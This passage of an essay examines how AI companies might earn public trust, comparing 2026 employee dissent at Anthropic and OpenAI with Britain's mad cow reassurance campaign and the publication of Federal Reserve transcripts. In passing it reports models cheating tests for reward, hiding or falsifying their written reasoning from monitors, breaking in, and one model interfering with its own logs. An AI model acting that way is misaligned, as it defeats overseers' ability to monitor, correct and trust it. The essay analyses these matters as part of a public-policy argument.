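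President Trump commented on Monday, September 14, in posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and complained of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

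Trump's question doesn't fit well with Sacks's accusation. Sacks thought the companies wanted rules because the rules would make them richer, while Trump thought strong rules would ruin them. If Trump is right about the money, the request for regulation deserves some belief, because the companies were asking for rules that would hurt them financially rather than rules they would profit from. Both men nonetheless concluded that the public should ignore the request.

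The charge of coordination has slightly more evidence behind it. paddo reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. This shows that Coxon talked to the newspaper in advance, as people with an announcement often do. It has no bearing on whether he was right or whether Hubinger and Marks meant what they wrote.

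The government's hostility later changed somewhat. Amodei wrote in November that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The warnings may have contributed, though politicians were also thinking about Hugging Face and the midterm elections.

### Doubts about unreleased models

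On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released to the public. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates". Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

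Their doubts were partly technical. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Developers try to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

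OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson gave one example, saying Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. In their replies, neither company disputed that staff had these doubts.

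The report is hard to evaluate because the sources are anonymous and supplied no test data. A reader can't tell which model hid its reasoning, how often, or whether a second team got the same result. Some of the people who described the debates did not work at either company, and Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so two dozen people can't establish how common the view is. Nolan also mentions a letter, signed in July by more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs, calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter is better evidence of numbers, but wanting such tools is a much milder position than wanting to stop training.

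Anonymity also makes the sources' sincerity harder to judge than Coxon's, because talking to a reporter without giving a name is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a job. It does, however, let people speak who could not afford to resign. Some staff were discussing keeping the best models for internal use as a remedy. Anyone can try out a released model and publish what it does, but with unreleased models outsiders would depend even more on what employees chose to tell them.

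### What private argument was like for one employee

Ivan Vendrov's *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) is less alarming and more informative about how private discussion works from day to day. It covers October 2022 to May 2023, when about forty people worked in the office. Vendrov had a junior job, wrote from memory, and warns readers not to take the account as a description of "what Anthropic is like".

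Vendrov had expected to help decide how the company would put its models to beneficial use. By November he had found that most of those decisions had already been made, and that the company was pursuing dull applications such as automated customer support to bring in revenue and train bigger models. He doubted that its approach to alignment would keep working as models grew. But his colleagues were brilliant and the leadership was "very responsive to criticism", so, he writes, "I swallow my doubts." In December he still felt the work was not what mattered, and still couldn't win any of the arguments. When he told his manager he wasn't working on projects he believed in, the manager suggested working longer hours to fit those in as well.

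Vendrov may have lost the arguments because he was wrong. He admits to liking his own grand theories too much, and a company can't change course whenever a new employee has a bad feeling. But even someone who took part in the discussions had trouble telling whether the company had considered his criticism and rejected it for good reasons, or had listened politely and was never likely to act on it.

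By late 2026, some former sympathizers had stopped giving Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who never worked at Anthropic, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its aim of putting "safety and humans at the center". On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters.

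### Sincere people, unproven companies

Resigning can show that an employee is sincere, because the employee may give up a lot to do it. According to paddo, Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July and left before any of his shares had vested, a few months before one of the largest share sales in history. That is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, though he had known Anthropic from the inside for ten weeks at most. His resignation is not evidence that Anthropic is careful, and if anything it should count against the company.

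Suppose that an outsider gives a 40% chance that a firm is careful. Suppose also that, in a given year, somebody resigns in public protest at half of careful firms and 80% of careless ones. These numbers are invented, but they allow for the fact that careful firms hire worriers. After hearing of a resignation, the outsider should put the chance that the firm is careful at

0.40 × 0.50 / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 0.29

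The event makes the outsider take the danger more seriously, but it also lowers confidence in the firm from 40% to 29%. Attention can rise while trust falls, even if everyone is rational and well informed.

Some critics accepted that the people warning them were sincere. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, quotes the technology investor Gavin Baker, who thought that Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believed that Amodei had a conscience and meant what he wrote, but still concluded that the concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". More proof of sincerity would not have changed these critics' minds, though it might have changed Trump's and Sacks's, since they doubted that the alarm was real.

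These reactions came from politicians, investors and commentators, who are not a representative sample of the public. Karpf suspects that most people interpreted the essay through their existing opinion of Amodei. If so, its average effect on trust may have been close to zero.

### Concern without control

Hubinger told the public that his company had no plan for a danger that he thought might kill everyone, and the company kept developing AI. To an outsider, that can look worse than being unaware of the danger. Nolan reports that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told journalists it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Wright (2026) observes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that neither company needs the government's permission to slow down, yet both have continued to train stronger systems.

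Both companies paused some of their testing after the summer's break-ins, OpenAI postponed its share sale, and Anthropic let in outside evaluators. It is unclear how much of this the dissenters caused, because Amodei's stated reasons for slowing down were the speed of progress and the attack on Hugging Face. The companies took these steps voluntarily and can reverse most of them. In February, Anthropic had already dropped one pledge to pause. No employee's objection obliged either company to act, and the public had no way to find out which objections had influenced their decisions.

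The companies answer that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody worse. Amodei made this argument about China, and Coxon said that Anthropic's staff made it about their competitors. The argument may be correct, but a careless company that wanted to keep going would make it too, so it gives outsiders almost no help in telling a careful company from a careless one.

### Warnings from people with something to sell

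Some sceptics think that talk of extinction is advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and that explanation makes little sense in his case, since he was leaving the industry and had nothing to sell. Such warnings also seem unlikely to attract investors to a share sale. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence of either candour or salesmanship.

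Regulatory capture is a better objection. Olson reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Karpf, who wants stricter regulation, says Amodei favours only rules that give Anthropic an advantage by requiring competitors to adopt testing it already does. He is also unimpressed by embedded evaluators without government enforcement. Various critics doubt that METR, the group Amodei suggested, is independent enough.

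A rule requiring safety tests meets Spence's condition for a convincing signal, because a company that really is careful already runs the tests and can comply cheaply. But a company that wanted to beat its rivals would also ask for a rule that was cheap for itself and expensive for them. The cost difference therefore makes the request both believable and suspicious, and an outsider can't determine the company's motive from the proposal alone. Sacks's dare was a sensible test in this respect, whatever his own motives, because Anthropic would lose its lead by slowing down alone, not protect it.

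Amodei says that Anthropic has passed tests of this kind. In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of the company's failings, and Amodei replied with safety decisions that he said had hurt the company a lot. They included backing SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, strict filters against biological misuse, delaying the Mythos model and clashing with the Pentagon. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prints the exchange. Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticizes the company, agrees that these decisions hurt it a lot and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, though he suspects that in several cases circumstances forced the company to act as it did.

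Calvin's list included half a trillion dollars of deals for computing power. It also included a letter to Congress that blamed break-ins by Anthropic's models on "misconfiguration" and not on the models' own goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. A voter who has never heard of SB 53 is unlikely to weigh the two lists against each other, and would have trouble judging how much most of the items matter.

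### Is open dissent a good sign?

One could also draw the opposite lesson from September. Hubinger contradicted his industry's reassuring tone in front of 41 million viewers, a few weeks before his employer was due to sell shares. A company that wanted to hide its problems would presumably have stopped him. OpenAI's exit agreements are an example of how a company can try to do that. A workplace is surely safer when people dare to say "we do not yet have a plan". Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture but still considers it inadequate.

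Suppose, still using invented numbers, that careful firms are three times as likely as careless ones to let a senior employee say such a thing. Hearing Hubinger should then raise the outsider's estimate from 29% to about 56%, higher than it was before anyone resigned. This increase depends on the factor of three. Even if Anthropic's managers cared only about money, they had reason not to punish the company's head of alignment science for describing these dangers, because Anthropic recruits people by promising to take them seriously, and punishing him would have badly hurt recruitment and publicity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called publicly for "extreme caution" that week, and two of its safety staff said that the labs should slow down. If every leading lab now tolerates this kind of talk, the factor is nearer to one, and the estimate stays close to 29%.

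Open dissent probably makes a company safer, since managers can't act on worries that nobody mentions. To gain confidence from it, outsiders would also need to see an objection that put the company at some disadvantage and learn what happened next. The closest example in these months was the pretraining delay that Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned to Mills. The spokesperson didn't say which model it concerned, how long it lasted or who had asked for it.

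## Official reassurance during Britain's mad cow crisis

If warnings from employees don't make people trust AI companies, steady reassurance from the top may not either. For about seven years before March 1996, British ministers and officials told the public that British beef was safe, while their scientific advisers thought it probably was but could not rule out a disaster. Most of those ministers and officials believed what they said, but when it turned out to be wrong, the public could hold years of confident statements against them.

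### A "remote" risk

Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in late 1986. This fatal disease, which leaves a cow's brain full of tiny holes, spread through cattle feed made partly from the remains of other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. Sheep had carried a similar disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries without apparent harm to the people who ate them, and officials hoped the same would be true of BSE. For the first half of 1987, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food restricted what its scientists could tell outsiders about the disease.

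In 1988, the government asked a small group of scientists led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood for advice. In February 1989, they called the risk to humans "remote" but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Together, the two statements described fairly well what anyone knew at the time. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance for years but rarely mentioned the warning, so the scientists' provisional opinion gradually came to be presented as a government guarantee.

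In November 1989, the government banned the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection, such as brain and spinal cord, from human food. Then in May 1990, scientists reported that a cat had died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE might be able to cross between species. The farming minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. This was good evidence that he was sincere, since he presumably wouldn't have done it if he had thought the beef dangerous. But he knew no more about the disease than his advisers did, so the gesture didn't provide any evidence about whether the beef was safe.

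### The announcement of March 1996

On March 20, 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons that doctors had found a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal brain disease, in ten unusually young patients. The government's advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban on certain cattle organs in food. A week later, the European Union banned British beef exports worldwide. The new disease, variant CJD, eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

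Ministers also said that people could still eat British beef with confidence because the dangerous organs were now kept out of food. This assurance had better grounds than many earlier ones, but it came from the same government and sounded much the same.

The reassurance caused only part of the damage. Anyone who learned that beef had probably given ten people a fatal disease had reason to avoid it, whatever the government had said in 1990. Beef sales would have fallen under a franker government too, perhaps earlier. But that government would probably have lost less credibility, because people who have heard "probably safe, but very serious if we're wrong" have less reason to feel deceived when the bad outcome arrives.

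### What the Phillips Inquiry concluded

The Labour government elected in 1997 set up an inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips, which reported in October 2000. According to the government's statement to the House of Lords (Hansard, 2000), the inquiry had to judge the response to the crisis "taking into account the state of knowledge at the time".

The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* reported that his inquiry cleared ministers and officials of the most serious charge, that they had deliberately lied. The inquiry found that they had wanted to prevent a consumer panic and protect beef exports, but that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake and often had little basis in fact. The Independent quoted the inquiry on the officials: "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". Many of them felt this way even though they could see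 objectively that the risk existed.

In a Commons debate on the findings (Hansard, 2001), MPs discussed Phillips's view that the government had not trusted the public with uncertainty and that the object of its policy "was sedation". One MP said that farmers and the families of CJD victims felt "bitterly betrayed" because nobody then in office had apologised or explained the misinformation.

The Independent reported the inquiry's finding that the government's scientific advisory committees had repeatedly toned down their assessments of risk to avoid alarming the public. A minister could therefore quote the experts accurately and still mislead people. Phillips recommended that committees stop doing this, and added that "uncertainty can justify action", so a government doesn't have to prove a danger before acting on it.

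The reassurance also appears to have weakened the precautions it relied on, making beef less safe. Phillips found that the government had not explained the possible risk to humans even to the people who had to enforce those precautions. Slaughterhouse workers and inspectors were supposed to remove every piece of spinal cord, a tedious job, while ministers said on television that there was nothing to worry about. In 1995, government vets found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat.

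### A new agency that meets in public

Britain had begun changing the system before Phillips reported. Until 2000, the farming ministry was responsible for both promoting British agriculture and protecting the people who ate its products. In April of that year, the new Food Standards Agency took over consumer protection. It answers to Parliament through health ministers, its board discusses policy in public meetings, and the law lets it publish its advice to ministers. Ministers can still reject that advice, but publishing it makes it harder for them to quote only the reassuring parts.

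In October 2000, the trade publication Just Food carried the agency's response to Phillips. The agency pledged that vital information on food risks would "never again" be withheld from the public, and said "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so". It could have made that pledge without meaning it, but it also promised that the board would discuss the inquiry's findings at a public meeting, where anyone who doubted the pledge could listen.

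The agency soon had to explain an uncertainty about sheep, which had eaten some of the same feed as cattle and might have caught BSE. It told the public that the risk was theoretical and unconfirmed, and that it was not advising people to stop eating lamb. Southwood's group had reached a similar judgement about beef in 1989, but this time the public heard about both the possible risk and the reassurance.

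It is hard to measure how much trust the agency won back. Its consumer surveys began only when it opened, so they contain no figure from before the crisis. Even a steady rise since then would be hard to attribute to open meetings, because people may have relaxed as the danger passed. The number of BSE cases in British cattle fell from more than 37,000 in 1992 to under 1,500 in 2000, and the very large epidemic of human cases that some scientists had feared never arrived. The agency's creation also introduced independence, open meetings and published advice at once, so we can't tell from its history which mattered most.

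### Why knowing more changes little

Officials who reassure the public are often relying on the deficit model, and two kinds of research have tested it.

The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Rain had washed radioactive caesium onto their hills, and the government stopped them from selling sheep. Scientists said at first that the restrictions would last about three weeks. They had relied on measurements from lowland clay, which binds caesium, but grass kept absorbing it from the acid, peaty soil of the hills. The last restrictions ended only in 2012.

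The farmers saw the scientists make other mistakes that local people could have prevented. In one experiment, researchers fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers told them that hill sheep do badly when penned in, and the researchers eventually abandoned the experiment. Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where the authorities had been secretive about a reactor fire in 1957. Teaching the farmers more radiation physics would not have removed that suspicion, because it was about how the authorities had behaved.

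Wynne studied one group in unusual circumstances. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) provides broader evidence, combining 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries since 1989. Respondents answered factual questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and gave their opinions of science in general or of a particular technology. The researchers calculated how strongly knowledge and attitudes were related among people of the same age, sex and education.

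On average, someone whose knowledge was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between a middling score and one in the top sixth) had an attitude only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. For attitudes to science in general, the figure was 0.14, which means knowledge accounted for about 2% of the differences between people. General scientific knowledge had almost no relation to attitudes to genetically modified food, and a slightly negative one to attitudes to environmental science. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted attitudes to modified food somewhat better, with an effect of about 0.07, so relevant knowledge may matter more than general knowledge.

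Knowledge may still matter, because the average effect stayed positive even when Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of zero to allow for unfavourable surveys they might have missed. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 149,014 people in 144 countries, reported a similar figure of 0.158 for general attitudes, and better-informed people were more positive everywhere except Morocco. However, its knowledge test was crude, as one of the three questions asked only whether people had ever heard of a vaccine.

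Neither study followed people as they learned something new, so the effect of teaching them could be larger or smaller than these numbers. Both also measured attitudes to science rather than trust in an institution, and a person can admire immunology but distrust a drug company. Still, if knowing more made people much more favourable, the surveys should show a stronger relationship than this, and the polls on AI don't show one either.

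### Losing trust and gaining it

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that conflicts over risk come from a political system in which many people can take part and from technological and social changes that destroy trust, not from public ignorance or irrationality. He also argued that trust is much easier to lose than to gain.

Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998) describes his evidence, a survey of 103 college students. The students read 45 invented news items about the managers of a fictitious nuclear power plant and rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers. Bad news, such as officials lying about an accident, had a much larger effect than good news, such as a year without safety problems. The only good news that had much effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists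 with the legal power to shut the plant down.

Slovic suggested several reasons for the difference. Bad events are usually specific and easy to notice, while good management mostly consists of nothing happening. People also tend to find bad news more believable, and once they distrust an institution they avoid it, so they never see evidence that might change their minds.

Some of this asymmetry is perfectly rational. Suppose that a plant is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful plant gets through a year without an accident 99% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) After a quiet year, the chance that the plant is careful is

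0.50 × 0.99 / (0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.52

After an accident, it is

0.50 × 0.01 / (0.50 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.10) ≈ 0.09

A quiet year raises the estimate by 2 percentage points, and an accident lowers it by 41. After an accident, it would take about 24 quiet years for the estimate to get back to 50%. This difference is rational and fair to the plant, because even careless plants usually get through a year without an accident, so an accident is much better evidence than a quiet year.

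Later researchers questioned how general Slovic's result was. His good and bad events were not equally dramatic, so part of the difference may have come from his choice of examples. Mathew White and Richard Eiser argued that the asymmetry depends on how specific the information is and how dangerous the hazard seems. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found the same pattern in a British survey about genetically modified food, but also found that people interpreted news in line with what they already believed. If so, one failure may do little harm to a widely admired institution, and good news would do little for an institution most people already distrust, which is closer to the position of AI companies in the United States.

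### Admitting the drawbacks

The BSE case doesn't prove that all communication fails. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested several kinds of message in experiments with more than 13,000 people. Half were Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some participants read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine, while others read open descriptions of its good or bad features.

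Openness about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance, which an authority might choose in order to get more people vaccinated, did not make them any more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. People were reacting to a short text, though, so the experiments can't show whether the extra trust would last through a year of ordinary news.

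An admission like this works because it goes against the speaker's interests. Health authorities want people to accept vaccines, so listeners have trouble finding a selfish reason for the authorities to mention a drawback. Listeners can then believe the admission, and may also give more credit to what the authorities say about the benefits.

Other studies support this less strongly. In a British experiment from April 2021, summarised by The Communication Initiative, 2,928 adults read either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines or a balanced one that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. On average, they found the two messages about equally trustworthy. In a second experiment, on nuclear power, people found the balanced message more trustworthy. In both experiments, the balanced message did better among people who started out neutral or hostile, the group an institution with a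 trust problem most needs to reach.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* covered 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91% blamed messages they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt key information was missing. But when shown sample messages, participants ranked a fully transparent one and one that gave only the benefits as equally trustworthy.

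Officials can also admit too much uncertainty. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines (2026)* reports a 2026 experiment in which one group read a revised vaccine statement from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that emphasised uncertainty, another read the earlier version and a third read neither. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, people who read the revision thought vaccines were riskier and trusted the CDC less, whatever their politics. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of the researchers, told the University of Copenhagen (2026) that stressing uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence".

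This fits Petersen's results if accuracy is what matters. Petersen's open messages told people about a vaccine's actual drawbacks, while the revised CDC statement suggested more doubt than most scientists have. In 1989, the government could have accurately said that beef was probably safe, but that nobody was sure, and that it was banning some organs for that reason. This would have reassured people less than Gummer's hamburger did, but it would still have been true in 1996.

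### Safety blogs and reports

An AI company that writes about the safety of its own products is in much the same position as the old farming ministry, because it has to both sell the product and warn people about it. Its researchers may privately think that a new model is probably safe but that their tests could have missed something serious. If the company writes in its blog post only that the model is probably safe, it is repeating what ministers did with Southwood's advice, even if every sentence is true and everyone involved means well.

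The research suggests that a company would gain more by publishing the second half. A sentence such as "Our test missed this danger in three of the ten cases we planted, and we released the model anyway for these reasons" might lose customers, which makes it more believable. The failures at slaughterhouses suggest that candour may also matter inside the company. Engineers who keep reading that their model is safe could start to treat a tedious check as a formality.

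But AI companies can't count on the same credit as health authorities. Petersen's participants were judging public bodies that don't profit from selling vaccines. Since some listeners take an AI company's talk of danger for advertising, the admission also has to make the product look worse. A failed safety test does this better than a prediction about superintelligence. Scientists also agree less about the most serious AI risks than about vaccines, so readers have more trouble telling an honest statement of uncertainty from an exaggerated one.

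Outsiders will also find it harder to catch an AI company's mistakes. Doctors outside the farming ministry diagnosed the ten patients of 1996, and their diagnoses forced the government to change its position. If an AI company leaves a failed test out of its report, outsiders may have no way to find out. Britain also gave the job of warning the public to people who were not responsible for selling beef, rather than just asking the farming ministry to be more candid. An AI company can't make that change by writing more candid blog posts.

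## Publishing the transcripts of US Federal Reserve meetings

An AI company could go further than candid blog posts and publish its internal arguments. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did something similar in the 1990s, when it began releasing transcripts of the meetings at which it sets interest rates. Its officials had assumed for years that outsiders would never read their exact words. Economists have compared what the officials said before and after they suddenly learned that the transcripts would be public. Publicity seems to have made them prepare more and challenge their chairman less.

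### Four locked drawers

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets eight times a year, mainly to set a target for the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional reserve banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at each meeting.

Until 1976, the committee released a detailed account of each meeting after five years, including who had said what. *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016) describes how a demand for more openness ended this practice. A law student sued to see the accounts sooner, and two courts agreed with him. The chairman, Arthur Burns, feared further lawsuits and persuaded the committee to stop writing the accounts. The Fed eventually won the case. The new record of the January 1977 meeting was 31 pages long, compared with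 123 for the old-style account of a meeting a year earlier. It credited opinions to "a number of members".

Burns also told staff to keep their rough transcripts, in case the Fed ever had to reconstruct the missing accounts. The typed transcripts accumulated in four locked file drawers near the chairman's office. Members knew that staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, but most believed that nothing survived once staff had recorded over the tape. Notes on the Crises (2026) describes how a senior official, Stephen Axilrod, sought permission to destroy the transcripts but found nobody willing to give it.

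The transcripts came to light in October 1993 because Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, was demanding to know what records the Fed kept. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, told his colleagues about them on a conference call. Some governors had probably known for years, but other members were shocked. In November, the Fed's committee agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay. It chose five years mainly because Greenspan and others thought this was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend. From then on, members could assume that transcripts of future meetings would be released in the same way, though the committee made this formal only in 1995.

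Greenspan had argued against publication. He told Congress that the committee could not work well if members had to worry that the public would read their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions".

The transcripts revealed no conspiracy. Todd, whose history the Kansas City Fed published, thinks trying to hide them caused the Fed far more trouble than anything in them. In January 1994, the Fed let congressional staff listen to the tape of the October call, but Gonzalez, the Fed's fiercest critic, went on claiming that officials had conspired to mislead Congress. The economists who later studied the transcripts didn't measure public trust, so their work is mainly evidence about whether publicity improves a discussion.

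### Less disagreement and more preparation

Because members hadn't expected publication, economists could treat it as a natural experiment. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared 72 meetings that Greenspan chaired before and after the discovery, between 1989 and 1997. It looked at whether each member had objected aloud to Greenspan's proposal, because official votes understated disagreement. Meade had already found from the transcripts that members dissented in 7.5% of votes but disagreed about interest rates around 30% of the time in discussion.

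After 1993, members were less likely to voice objections, even when Meade and Stasavage controlled for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. Voting didn't change, which makes sense because the Fed had published votes all along. The researchers concluded that publicity may have helped Greenspan's views to dominate. That would be a serious problem on a committee that already follows its chair closely. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025) reports that the final decision reflects the chair's preferred change in rates almost one-for-one.

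*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) gives an idea of how large the effect was. Across 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, from 29%, and by about 4 points among regional presidents. But a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. For example, the economy was calmer in the later 1990s, so members may have had less to argue about.

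Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with this problem by comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. All members face the same economy, but publicity should affect newcomers more because they have less established reputations. The researchers followed the 19 members who were serving when the transcripts came to light, from four years before to four years after. They used software to sort the members' words into 40 topics, and also counted questions, statements and numbers. They separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, from the discussion of policy, in which members react to the chairman's proposal.

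| What members did | Part of the meeting | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted numbers | Economy | +53% | +48% |
| Quoted numbers | Policy | +45% | +78% |
| Spoke words | Policy | +30% | Not statistically significant |
| Made separate statements | Policy | −16% | −34% |
| Asked questions | Policy | −29% | −52% |

The last column compares a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the committee's average before publication. Members evidently brought more data and made longer speeches, but talked to each other less. The Fed also began lightly editing its transcripts around this time. The editing may have removed some short remarks and exaggerated the average drop in statements, but it doesn't obviously explain why newcomers changed more than veterans.

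Newcomers raised a wider range of topics when they discussed the economy, presumably because they had prepared more. When the committee turned to policy, they raised a narrower range. Compared with veterans, they also became 3.5% more likely, relative to the earlier average, to go along with Greenspan. The evidence of conformity is weaker than the evidence of preparation. When Hansen and colleagues applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken dissent, the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.

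To find out which effect mattered more, they measured influence by checking whether the topics a member raised turned up later in other people's remarks. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose 1.6% to 12.4% relative to veterans', depending on the formula. The researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. The measure is imperfect because a newcomer who just repeats the committee's usual themes will also seem to predict what Greenspan says next.

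Iaryczower and colleagues reached a similarly favourable conclusion. They modelled what each member knew and wanted, and used the model to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. Publicity made correct recommendations more likely overall, helping in recessions but doing harm in booms. Members who habitually favoured high or low rates seem to have suppressed that bias to look competent and impartial. Some of the objections that disappeared may therefore have been bad ones, so less disagreement isn't always a loss. These findings depend on the model being accurate.

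The Fed's chairman may affect its deliberations more than publicity does. LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) reports that sentences containing words typical of reasoned argument made up 14.3% of the transcripts before the increase in transparency and 18.6% after it. But most of the shift began in August 1987, when Greenspan became chairman.

### The case for closed doors

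People who want to keep a discussion private usually argue, as Greenspan did, that nobody thinks aloud in front of an audience. They also point out that people change their minds more easily when no one outside has heard their original opinion. James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution, thought the convention of 1787 succeeded partly because its delegates met in secret.

In her 2004 article *Behind Closed Doors*, the political theorist Simone Chambers argued that publicity can improve arguments, because having to explain a position exposes weak reasoning and having to explain it to everyone discourages arguments that serve only a few. But a large audience can tempt speakers to flatter it, hide their doubts and refuse to back down. Chambers called this "plebiscitory reason". People may think more carefully in private, but they may also slide into what she called "private reason",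 which satisfies those in the room but might not satisfy anyone else.

The staff thread about the model that interfered with its own logs contains an example, the argument that a week of idle computers costs millions of dollars. That argument persuades people who work for the company, but a manager who had to make it to the public would probably look for a better one, or run the extra test. The political theorist Jon Elster called this pressure the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", because people who have to pretend to care about the common good may end up making decisions that serve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of public deliberation starts from this idea.

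Supporters of secrecy don't generally think it frees people from explaining themselves. *Open versus Closed Deliberation*, a chapter of the 2021 book *Secret Government*, defends private deliberation among legislators if outsiders can still hold them accountable. Chambers told the news site IVN that people who deliberate in private must be ready to give "reasons and justifications" for doing so.

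The Fed's experience fits only part of Chambers's worry about audiences. Its members became more cautious and more scripted, but they didn't start speaking to win public approval, perhaps because the public wouldn't read the transcripts for five years. An AI company that broadcast its meetings live would have more reason to expect speeches aimed at investors or Congress.

### Watching a decision and hearing the reasons

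A company can show people how its staff argued, or it can tell them afterwards what it decided and why. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls these transparency in process and transparency in rationale. Experiments by Jenny de Fine Licht, also a political scientist, help show which of them makes people more willing to accept a decision.

De Fine Licht reported her first results in *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011). She gave people information about how health services decide which patients and treatments take priority, and those who learned more tended to trust health care less. She suggested that the information had made them aware that somebody was setting priorities at all. Many people may likewise not know that AI companies release models while their own staff still disagree about the risks, and they would learn this from a transcript.

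*When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), which she wrote with Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam, was more encouraging. Participants read short descriptions of representatives making a decision at a school. In some versions the process was open, in others the representatives met privately and explained themselves carefully afterwards, and in others they gave no explanation. Openness made participants more willing to accept the procedure, but a careful explanation after a closed meeting usually worked just as well. An open process did better only when the representatives behaved almost ideally, listening to each other and arguing about the common good.

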